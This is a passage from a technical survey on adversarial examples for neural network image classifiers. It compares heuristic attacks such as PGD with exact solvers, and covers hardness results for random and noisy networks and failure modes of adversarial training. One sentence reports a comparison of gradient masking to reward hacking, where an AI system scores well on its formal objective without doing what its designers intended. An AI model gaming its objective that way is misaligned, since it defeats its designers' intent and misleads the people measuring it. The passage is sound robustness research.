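### UG100: seven attacks against an exact solver

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison of distances and released the results as a dataset called UG100. They used 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three architectures in three ways each: normally, with PGD adversarial training, and with PGD adversarial training plus pruning and an extra loss term that makes ReLUs easier to verify. The 18 networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

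They ran seven heuristic attacks on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example any of them found. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the closely related basic iterative method, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Brendel–Bethge attack and plain uniform noise. They then computed the minimum distance in the ℓ∞ norm with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

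The mean distance found by the pool of seven attacks was 4.09% too high on MNIST and 2.21% too high on CIFAR-10. A faster set of attack parameters, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave 4.65% and 2.04%, so using far more computation on the same attacks changed little. The choice of attacks mattered more. Three of them (the basic iterative method, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner) predicted the true distance almost as well as all seven in most settings, and removing FGSM and uniform noise made almost no difference.

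Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line that predicts the true distance from the pool's distance. The average R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. R² measures how consistently the two distances are related, not how close they are, so an attack whose distances were always 10% too high would have an R² of 1. An R² of 0.992 also leaves a typical prediction error of about 9% of the standard deviation of the true distances, which can be enough to put an image on the wrong side of a fixed radius.

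The pool of attacks came within 1/255 of the true distance on 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 79.8% of the MNIST images. A change of 1/255 is the smallest an 8-bit image can represent, but it is half of ε = 2/255, a common perturbation limit for CIFAR-10.

These figures are for the best of seven attacks, several of which search directly for the nearest adversarial example. A single PGD run in training is a much weaker search. The networks were also weak classifiers on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 32% and 56% on unaltered images, because larger networks would have taken the solver too long.

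### The examples the solver did not finish

Marro and Lombardi left out every example for which MIPVerify did not reach a proven optimum, which excluded an average of 11.95% of examples on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10. If the attacks did unusually well or badly on those examples, the reported averages are inaccurate.

Attacks probably did worse on the cases that solvers did not finish. Solvers tend to run out of time when many neurons are unstable, and a region with many unstable neurons can have more linear pieces and more local maxima where an attack gets stuck. The comparison by Carlini and colleagues hints that unfinished cases differ from finished ones. The averages for the ordinary network imply that the attack's average distance was about 0.08 in the 52 cases that the solver did not finish, compared with 0.042 in the 38 that it did.

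This isn't conclusive. The solver finished more cases on the adversarially trained network, even though distances there were about five times as large, so a large distance doesn't by itself make a case hard. The same absolute error is also a smaller percentage of a larger distance, which would push the average the other way.

If the pool's distances were 20% too high on every missing example, the average overestimate across all examples would rise to about 6% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The attacks would still be fairly accurate on average, but their errors would be concentrated in the examples that nobody has been able to check.

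### Why a small error matters at a fixed radius

Suppose the nearest adversarial example to an image is at distance 0.098 and the attacks find one at 0.102, only 4% farther away. With ε = 0.1, the image is vulnerable, but the example the attacks found is outside the threat set. A test based on these attacks would wrongly count the image as robust.

If an attack's distances were always 4.09% too high, then at ε = 0.1 it would wrongly count as robust every image whose true distance is between 0.0961 and 0.1. If the true distances were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, this would affect about 2% of the images. If training had moved a quarter of the images into that band, it would affect all of those, with the same average error of 4.09%. The average error in UG100 therefore can't be converted into an error in robust accuracy without knowing how many images have true distances just below ε.

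Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for the consistent part of the error. Dividing 0.102 by 1.0409 gives 0.098, which is on the correct side of ε for this image. The corrected distance is only an estimate, because no adversarial example or proof supports it, and the same correction can give too low a distance for other images.

All three studies measured distances or counted errors, but adversarial training requires the perturbation with the highest loss. An attack could find an adversarial example for every vulnerable image and still stop far below the maximum loss, and none of these comparisons would show it.

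### Brackets for larger networks

On larger networks, the exact answer is usually available for only some images, so the robust accuracy is known only to within a range. Ladner and colleagues include such results for six convolutional networks with certified training. The organizer Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, the upper end of the range is the certified share plus the unresolved share.

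| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified robust | Unresolved | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
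| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

A gap between certified accuracy and the upper limit doesn't show which of the two is loose. The 14.33% of images in the gap in the second row might all be robust, with bounds too weak to prove it, or all vulnerable, with adversarial examples that the search failed to find. In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy but the wide one has the higher upper limit, so we can't tell which is more robust.

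### How PGD did in the 2026 competition

One of the 2026 entries, SuperSimple, shows how much PGD can find alone. Kaulen built it as a baseline that runs PGD and then tries to prove robustness with simple bounds, without any branching. Its counterexamples therefore all come from PGD, and we can compare them with those found by complete tools:

- On CIFAR-100 image classifiers, PGD succeeded in all 33 cases for which any tool found an adversarial example. The best tool left 40 of the 200 cases unresolved.
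- On TinyImageNet, it succeeded in 35 of 39 cases, with 22 of 200 unresolved.
- On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues first verified, it succeeded in 38 of 47 cases. Complete tools settled all 186 cases.
- On SoundnessBench, a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, it succeeded in none of 45 cases.

The perfect score on CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD and the complete tools may all have missed adversarial examples in some of the 40 unresolved cases. The collision-avoidance result doesn't have this uncertainty, and there PGD missed 9 of 47 violations (19%) on networks with only five inputs.

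SoundnessBench shows that PGD can fail completely on networks of moderate size, but its designers chose the problems to be hard for PGD. They also developed α,β-CROWN, which found all 45 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a tool from another university, found 39.

The competition also included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, much as the hardness proofs do. Half the formulas were satisfiable, and none had more than 100 variables. The PGD baseline found valid counterexamples for 34 of the 50 satisfiable formulas. Four of the complete tools solved all 100 problems, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Instances of an NP-hard problem can still be easy for a complete solver at this size, even where PGD often fails.

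A benchmark of two small vision transformers tests PGD at its strongest, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. The networks are not pure ReLU networks and were trained mainly with PGD. The benchmark contains 200 CIFAR-10 cases, with ε = 1/255, in which PGD found no adversarial example and simple bounds could not prove robustness. No tool in 2026 found an adversarial example for any of them. The tool ACT reported that all 200 were robust, but the organizers had penalized ten of its answers on other benchmarks. The more reliable α,β-CROWN proved 123 robust. PGD therefore missed nothing in at least those 123 cases, and if ACT's answers are correct, it missed nothing in all 200. A thousand restarts take far more computation than any training run can devote to each image.

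### Networks beyond the reach of exact solvers

Exact solvers are limited by memory as well as time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes. By splitting the weights between two graphics processors, they cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Once the solver starts branching, however, most of the memory goes to parameters it stores for each neuron, which splitting the weights doesn't reduce.

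For still larger networks, researchers can only compare heuristics with one another. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, searched for the highest output of ReLU networks with random rather than trained weights and up to eight hidden layers of 10,000 units each. They tested 36 combinations of size and depth, with 20 networks for each and two hours per run.

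The strongest alternative to gradient search tested was SimplexWalk, which solves a linear program to find the best point in the current linear piece, then steps just past it into the next piece. SimplexWalk did best on the smallest networks, but gradient methods overtook it as the networks grew because each of their steps needs much less computation. Plain projected gradient ascent did worse overall than versions that jump to a random point near the best one found so far whenever progress stalls.

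Plain gradient ascent often stopped below the maximum on these networks, since another method found higher outputs. But Tong and colleagues did not run an exact solver. They cite earlier work in which SimplexWalk scaled better than Gurobi, a commercial solver that can prove optimality. Their results rank the heuristics but don't show how far the best one was from the true maximum.

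## Do random or noisy networks escape the hardness?

Tong and colleagues ranked their heuristics on random networks that are too large for exact solvers. But it is possible to prove that on most networks with random weights, one gradient step finds an adversarial example very close to the input. Exact attacks stay hard, however, on networks whose weights come from a hardness proof with a little random noise added.

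### A random linear classifier

Suppose the weight vector w has d independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. The input x has entries of size about 1, so its length is √d. The score w·x is then Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A step of length r along w or against it changes the score by about r, so a step of length around 1 usually flips the sign. That length is about ‖x‖/√d, which is about 3.6% of the length of x when d = 784.

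A step of the same length in a random direction would change the score by only about 1/28. A much shorter step usually wouldn't work in any direction, because a step of length r can change the score by at most r‖w‖. For this reason, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) describes ‖x‖/√d as essentially the smallest possible distance to an adversarial example.

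The proofs for random neural networks extend this picture by showing that the output at x is small compared with ‖x‖ times the length of the gradient, and that the gradient hardly changes over the short distance an attack needs.

### One gradient step on a random network

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first such theorem, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They scale x to length √d and follow the gradient continuously, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps. With high probability, the output at x has absolute value at most √(ln d), and the gradient has at least some constant length everywhere within a distance of order √(ln d) of x. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output enough to flip its sign.

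The gradient stays long because it is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero. A random matrix with far more columns than rows shortens the gradient by at most a constant factor, even with most of its columns set to zero. Few of the clearly active units switch off within such a short distance.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones, with images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they were trained and their hidden layers did not get narrower.

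Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, replaced the continuous path with one step. Their network has k hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x),

where ψ is the activation function, each wₗ is a random vector like w above, and each aₗ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For smooth ψ, the output and the gradient's length are both of constant order, and moving x by a distance r changes the gradient by only about r/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

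A ReLU network's gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so the proof for ReLU networks counts the units that switch. With d = 784, a perturbation of length 1 chosen without regard to the weights switches about 1.1% of the units and changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. An attacker uses the weights to choose the perturbation, so the proof has to bound the change for all perturbations of that length, which it does by checking a fine grid of them. The proof works if k is somewhat larger than d but smaller than an exponential in a power of d.

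For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that the step can also follow the direction Σ aₗwₗ, which does not depend on the input. In the satisfiability network, by contrast, the worst perturbation encodes the solution to a logic puzzle.

They also tested 10,000 pairs of a random network and a random input for each choice of d and k. With one hidden layer, a single step flipped the sign every time once d and k exceeded 50. The search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, but the smallest multiple that worked stayed about the same on average as d and k grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones had to be larger before every step succeeded.

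### Depth, width and other architectures

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in random networks with any fixed number of layers, if no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. Their proof splits the network at its bottlenecks, the layers narrower than every layer before them. The image of a ball of inputs has the lowest dimension at these layers, so it can be covered by a grid with the fewest points.

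The theorem holds in the limit of large width and does not cover networks of practical size. For ℓ hidden layers, the proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least about (ℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where D is the largest width. If all layers and the input are equally wide, this means more than 10⁷⁰⁰ units even for one hidden layer. The evidence for multi-layer networks that fit in a computer is the experiment by Bubeck and colleagues.

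Some limit on depth is necessary, because each random ReLU layer shrinks the angle between inputs. In wide layers, two inputs at a right angle are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° after two. Bartlett and colleagues proved that after d³ layers of suitable width, where d is the number of inputs to the network, the output is almost constant over the whole unit sphere with probability at least 90%. The output then has the same sign everywhere on the sphere, so no adversarial example exists. For d = 784, d³ is about 480 million layers. How sensitivity declines between a few layers and that depth is an open question.

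Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. The gradient at x depends on the first-layer weight matrix W through the hidden units' inputs Wx, which determine the slopes, and through the rest of W. Because W is Gaussian, the rest is independent of Wx, so the proof can fix Wx and treat the rest as fresh random numbers. Repeating this argument gives the output after the gradient step.

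Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, so their weight matrices contain far fewer independent random numbers. Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d still flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 95%. Their theorem requires smooth units, a fixed depth and layers that don't widen too much. They conjecture that it also holds for ReLUs.

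### How much of the maximum does one step reach?

These theorems show only that some perturbation changes the output's sign, and many perturbations may do that. But a proof that limits how much the gradient changes throughout a ball also bounds the maximum increase in the output. Suppose the gradient at every point within distance r of x differs from the gradient g at x by at most κ‖g‖. Then no perturbation in that ball can raise the output by more than (1 + κ)r‖g‖, while a step of length r along g raises it by at least (1 − κ)r‖g‖.

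In their proof for smooth units, Bubeck and colleagues bound κ by 1/10, so the step achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the largest possible increase. As d and k grow, κ tends to zero and this share approaches 100%, although for ReLUs the proven bound on κ shrinks only about as fast as d^(−1/8). A gradient attack on a random network of this kind therefore comes close to the global maximum over an ℓ2 ball, whereas Deng and colleagues' theorem on random softplus networks guaranteed only a local maximum.

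The exact maximum may still be hard to find, and the theorems don't determine at every radius whether an adversarial example exists. If the output and the gradient's length are both 1 and κ is 1/10, no adversarial example exists within distance 0.91, and one step is certain to find one by distance 1.11. Between those distances, a failed attack doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

A bound on κ that holds for most random weights doesn't certify any particular network. A verifier would have to bound the gradient over the whole ball for that network's weights. Montanari and Wu's theorem implies even less about the maximum, because it controls the output only along the gradient, and another direction might change the output much more.

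These theorems also differ from the hardness proofs in the size of the perturbation. In the cut and satisfiability networks, the attacker moves from the all-½ input to a corner of the unit box, a distance equal to the norm of the input. Bubeck and colleagues call this the macroscopic scale and note that even a random network may have a very complicated landscape at that scale. The constructions can be shrunk to a small ε, but only with much larger first-layer weights or much smaller differences in output.

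### Adding noise to a worst-case network

Hard instances might depend on exact relationships among the weights. In the satisfiability network, for example, one unit per clause must exactly cancel the surplus from extra true literals. If a little noise broke such relationships, exact attacks could be fast on all but a tiny fraction of networks.

Smoothed analysis tests this idea by letting an adversary choose the instance, adding random noise to it, and averaging the running time over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

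Soltanalian proved that noise doesn't rescue exact verification of ReLU networks. The proof goes as follows:

1. Start from a gap version of 3-SAT. Johan Håstad's work implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied.
2. Build the satisfiability network for a formula with m clauses. Its maximum output is m/3 in the satisfiable case and at most 3m/10 in the other. Set the threshold halfway between, at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.
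3. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. Round the results to a fine binary grid and clip them to the range from −2 to 2.
4. Bound the noise's effect on the output. Changing one incoming weight by t changes a hidden unit's output by at most t, because inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output weight then multiplies this by at most 2. Added up over all weights and biases, the change is at most 23m times the noise level times 0.8 on average, or about 0.009m.

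The margin is about 0.017m, nearly twice as large. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, while the random fluctuations in the noise's total effect grow only like √m. Using coarse estimates, Soltanalian shows that the noise leaves the answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). Making 64 separate copies of the formula ensures that m is at least 64, so this probability exceeds 99.96%.

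Ordinary 3-SAT would not have been enough, because one unsatisfied clause lowers the maximum by only 1/3, however large the formula is. That leaves a margin of 1/6 on either side of the threshold, and the bound on the noise's effect exceeds this margin once m reaches about 19.

Suppose an exact verifier ran in polynomial expected time on every network disturbed in this way. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, we could build its network, add the noise and run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. We would answer "satisfiable" if the verifier found the network unsafe. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e⁻⁸, the verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, and the computer's imperfect sampling of Gaussian noise adds at most another 1% to the probability of error.

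This would put every NP problem in BPP, the class of yes/no problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most theorists believe NP is not contained in BPP, an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The argument also applies to attacks whose failure doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. If a polynomial-time attack usually found an adversarial example in the noisy network whenever one existed, we could run it and answer "satisfiable" exactly when it succeeded. Because the margin is proportional to m, even an attack that usually reached 96% of the maximum output could distinguish the two cases.

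Soltanalian illustrated the role of the gap with copies of the eight-clause networks on three variables, for which a computer can find the exact maximum. At a noise level of 0.042, about 86 times the theorem's level, a single network kept its answer 69.5% of the time and a combination of 128 networks kept it 99.1%. At 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maximum to one side, and adding copies no longer raised the rate to 100%.

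The theorem therefore does not rule out that noise much larger than 2⁻¹¹ makes the problem easier. It also covers only noise on existing connections, and each hidden unit has at most three. If the noise also added a small weight between every input and every hidden unit, its total effect could grow like the number of inputs times m, and the margin in this proof would no longer be large enough.

Soltanalian stresses that the underlying networks are still worst-case networks. The theorem doesn't predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks, and it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for networks with few unstable neurons, few inputs or large margins produced by training.

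### An analogy: random quadratic functions

The results on random networks and noisy worst-case networks don't settle whether a problem can be easy to attack but still hard to certify. A simpler problem suggests that it can, though this problem is an analogy, not a model of a trained network.

The problem is to maximize xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric n × n matrix of Gaussian random numbers and every entry of x is 1/√n or −1/√n. Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The problem is NP-hard for worst-case matrices. When W is random and n is large, the maximum is close to 1.526. The problem has some connection to networks because a random two-layer network with quadratic units approaches a random quadratic function, up to a constant, as its width grows.

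A quick first attempt is to take the eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue and replace its entries by their signs, suitably scaled. This achieves about 1.273. *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that does much better. It starts near the centre of the cube, makes many small, nearly perpendicular moves, and finally rounds to a corner. For any ε > 0, it reaches at least 1 − ε of the maximum with high probability, in a number of steps proportional to n².

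Montanari's proof needed an assumption that physicists call full replica symmetry breaking. Roughly, it means that the similarity between two randomly chosen near-optimal solutions can take any value from zero up to some maximum. A gap in these values would suggest that good solutions form separate clusters, which researchers take as a sign that the problem is hard.

The assumption is now a theorem. *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) proved the version that Montanari used. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (Chen, 2026) added a version that describes the maximum directly, with a proof generated by ChatGPT 5.6. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work to order n²/ε for large enough n, not counting the computation of some functions that are the same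 for every matrix. It assumes a consequence of full replica symmetry breaking and doesn't rely on these proofs.

Certifying the maximum seems much harder. The largest eigenvalue of W is a valid upper bound, but it is about 2, which is 31% too high. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) gives evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a bound that is below 2 by any fixed amount.

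The argument hides a good solution in a random matrix W by keeping its eigenvalues and rotating its leading eigenvectors so that some corner of the cube achieves almost 2. A certificate has to be valid for every matrix, so no algorithm can certify a bound of 1.9 for these altered matrices. An algorithm that certified that bound for typical random matrices could therefore tell the two kinds apart, and that task appears to be hard.

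The evidence for this last step is that no low-degree polynomial in the data can tell the two kinds of matrix apart. This heuristic suggests the problem is hard but doesn't prove it from P ≠ NP. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refutes one general form of the conjecture behind the heuristic. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't provide a certificate for this problem.

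Bandeira and colleagues' second example carries over directly to ReLU networks. In a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, where m is much larger than n, a random assignment satisfies about ⅞ of the clauses, and no assignment does noticeably better. In the satisfiability network for such a formula, picking a corner of the unit box at random therefore gets close to the maximum output of about 7m/24 without using gradients. Yet certifying even that the output stays below m/3 appears to be hard unless m is far above n^(3/2).

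### Why no such theorem covers trained networks

An average-case theorem needs a probability distribution over instances. The random-network proofs assume that all weights are independent Gaussian numbers, and Montanari and Wu rely on this assumption when they treat part of a weight matrix as fresh random numbers. Training destroys this independence because each update changes all the weights together, using data and the effects of earlier updates. In adversarial training, each update also uses the perturbations that the attack has found. The resulting distribution of weights also depends on the distribution of natural images, which has no known formula. No one has a description of trained weights that is both accurate and simple enough for such a proof.

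Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. One reason to doubt that they do is that the networks Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but not PGD. This could not happen if the gradient stayed almost constant over the threat set.

A proof can sometimes use a property that training is known to produce instead of describing the weights. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem of this kind about two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs. If gradient flow produces a network that classifies every training example correctly, and there are at most about √d examples, the network is not robust. With 784 inputs, that limit is about 28 images. The theorem shows that small adversarial perturbations exist, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to find the worst one.

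A description of the weights of typical trained networks would not be enough to prove that their worst perturbation is hard to find. The evidence that the maximum of the random quadratic problem is hard to certify still rests on a heuristic, even though the problem's distribution is completely known.

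## Does training produce networks on which the attack is near-optimal?

Adversarial training changes the weights in response to the attack, which can make the attack better or worse at finding the maximum loss. Training with enough PGD steps tends to make the loss more linear around each training point, and a single signed gradient step maximizes a perfectly linear loss. But weight changes that send the attack in the wrong direction also lower the training loss. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes within a single training run.

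### How linear is the loss?

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight line around an input x:

γ = max over δ ∈ S of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The expression between the bars is the error in predicting the loss at x + δ from the gradient at x. If the loss is linear, γ is zero.

This number limits how much a single signed step (FGSM) can miss. In the ℓ∞ box, the linear prediction is highest at the point the signed step reaches, where it equals ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. The true loss differs from the prediction by at most γ everywhere in the box, so:

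- the highest loss in the box is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ;
- the loss after the signed step is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ − γ.

The step therefore falls short of the maximum by at most 2γ. The argument uses the gradient only at x, so it also works for ReLU networks.

Qin and colleagues trained large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varying only the number of PGD steps in the training attack. They then tested each network with a much stronger attack.

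| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

If γ is 0.1, one signed step reaches a loss within 0.2 of the highest. The worst perturbation then leaves the correct class with at least 82% of the probability it has after that step. If γ is 10, the bound on the gap is 20, which is useless because the loss is only 2.3 when a ten-class network guesses uniformly.

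The low values of γ are less certain than the high ones. γ is a maximum over the box, and Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 steps of PGD. Each measured value comes from an actual point in the box, so a γ of 10 proves that the loss is far from linear, but when PGD finds only 0.1, the true maximum may be larger. Even a proof that the attack's loss is within 0.2 of the maximum could leave open whether any perturbation in the box fools the network. With two classes, the attack might reach a loss of 0.6, which doesn't fool the network, while another perturbation reaches 0.8, which does.

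A simpler measure is gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found an alignment of 0.85 in a CIFAR-10 network before training, which fits the theorems about random networks. During the first part of FGSM training, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) also describe the loss at this stage as roughly linear.

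However, random points may give too favourable a picture. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that decision boundaries curve notably more in directions found by an adversarial search than in random directions.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the loss of ordinary ReLU networks becomes locally convex during training. Convexity alone does not make an attacker's problem easier, because the output of the cut network is also convex and its maximum is NP-hard to find.

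Engineers can also train for linearity directly. Qin and colleagues added γ to the training loss and estimated it with two gradient steps. The resulting network had 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a network trained with ordinary two-step adversarial training had 0%. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, their full method, which also penalizes the gradient, took 7 hours to train instead of 36 and gave higher accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255.

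### Training for fewer unstable neurons

Training can make the problem easier for exact solvers too. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for each ReLU that can switch on or off within the threat set. If interval bounds place the unit's input between l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

When l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable and l·u is positive, so the penalty is close to −1. A unit with a range from −1 to 3 is unstable, and its penalty is 0.96.

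Xiao and colleagues combined this penalty with simpler ways of shrinking a network. The table shows the effect on an MNIST network trained with PGD at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one method to those above it.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22 s |
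| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 503 | 12 s |
| + removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The times in the first two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first row covers only 100 images and had a limit of an hour per image instead of two minutes. The 2^k bound can be very pessimistic. In the last row, 101 unstable neurons allow about 10³⁰ on/off patterns, yet the solver took half a second on average.

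Across three values of ε on MNIST, the penalty alone made exact solving 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty left 16% as many unstable neurons, made solving 65 times faster, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, solving was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. At ε = 8/255, the penalized network classified 40.45% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 50.69% without the penalty.

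A network that is easy for an exact solver isn't necessarily easy for PGD. Xiao and colleagues ran a 40-step PGD attack on the same penalized networks. In the table below, the true robust accuracy is a range because the solver ran out of time on some images. The last column again leaves out images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

| Dataset and ε | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
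|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33–94.38% | 17–18% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.10% | 93.14% | 89.79–89.98% | 39–40% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68–81.70% | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93–47.79% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27–22.74% | 23–32% |

At ε = 0.3, PGD missed about two thirds of the vulnerable MNIST images on a network trained with PGD. The solver took less than three seconds per image on this network. The penalty probably didn't cause the misses, because PGD also missed between 56% and 69% of the vulnerable images on the network trained without the penalty.

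### Two ways for the training loss to fall

The training loss equals the true maximum minus the attack's shortfall, so it also falls if the shortfall grows.

An example with one pixel shows how small a change can be enough. Suppose the attacker can choose δ between −1 and 1, the margin is 1 − 3δ, and the loss is logistic. One signed step from δ = 0 goes to δ = 1, where the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.13, the true maximum. Now add three ReLU units to the margin:

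4 ReLU(δ + 0.01) − 8 ReLU(δ − 0.01) + 4 ReLU(δ − 0.03)

They create a spike of height 0.08 between −0.01 and 0.03 and cancel out everywhere else. At δ = 0 the margin now rises with δ, so the signed step goes to δ = −1 instead, where the loss is 0.02. The training loss has dropped by 99%, but the true maximum loss is still 2.13.

This spike is less effective against PGD. With a random start and steps of 0.1, PGD jumps over it and reaches δ = 1 about nine times in ten. But if the stretch with the reversed gradient were wider than 0.1, every run that started to its left would get stuck there. Taking more steps makes the attack harder to mislead, but it can still fail.

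*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) described this incentive and found signs of it in a large ImageNet classifier trained on a single-step attack. The single-step attack reached on average 7% of the loss reached by an iterative attack on this classifier, compared with 19% on an ordinary network with the same architecture. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average, so its loss had not simply become flat.

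The trained network misclassified 36.3% of the test images when the perturbations were computed on a different network, but only 26.6% when they were computed from its own gradient. An attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who doesn't, so the network's own gradient must have been misleading.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the effect to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designers intended. To counter it, they also train the network on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, because changes to its own weights can't make those perturbations weaker.

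### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the training data. At the same time, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so an engineer who measured only accuracy under the training attack would think the network had become twice as robust.

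*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the event in finer detail. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and a run with more frequent checkpoints showed that the drop took about 75 training batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, while the cosine between the single-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

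*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the collapse also occurs when training uses a one-step version of DeepFool instead of FGSM. It describes the collapse as overfitting to whichever weak attack the training uses.

Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network can be vulnerable to small perturbations even when it is robust to larger ones. They trained a network with FGSM at a fixed ε, such as 8/255, then moved test images by different distances along the FGSM direction. After the collapse, accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Training had lowered the loss at distance ε, the only distance the attack used, but not at some smaller distances.

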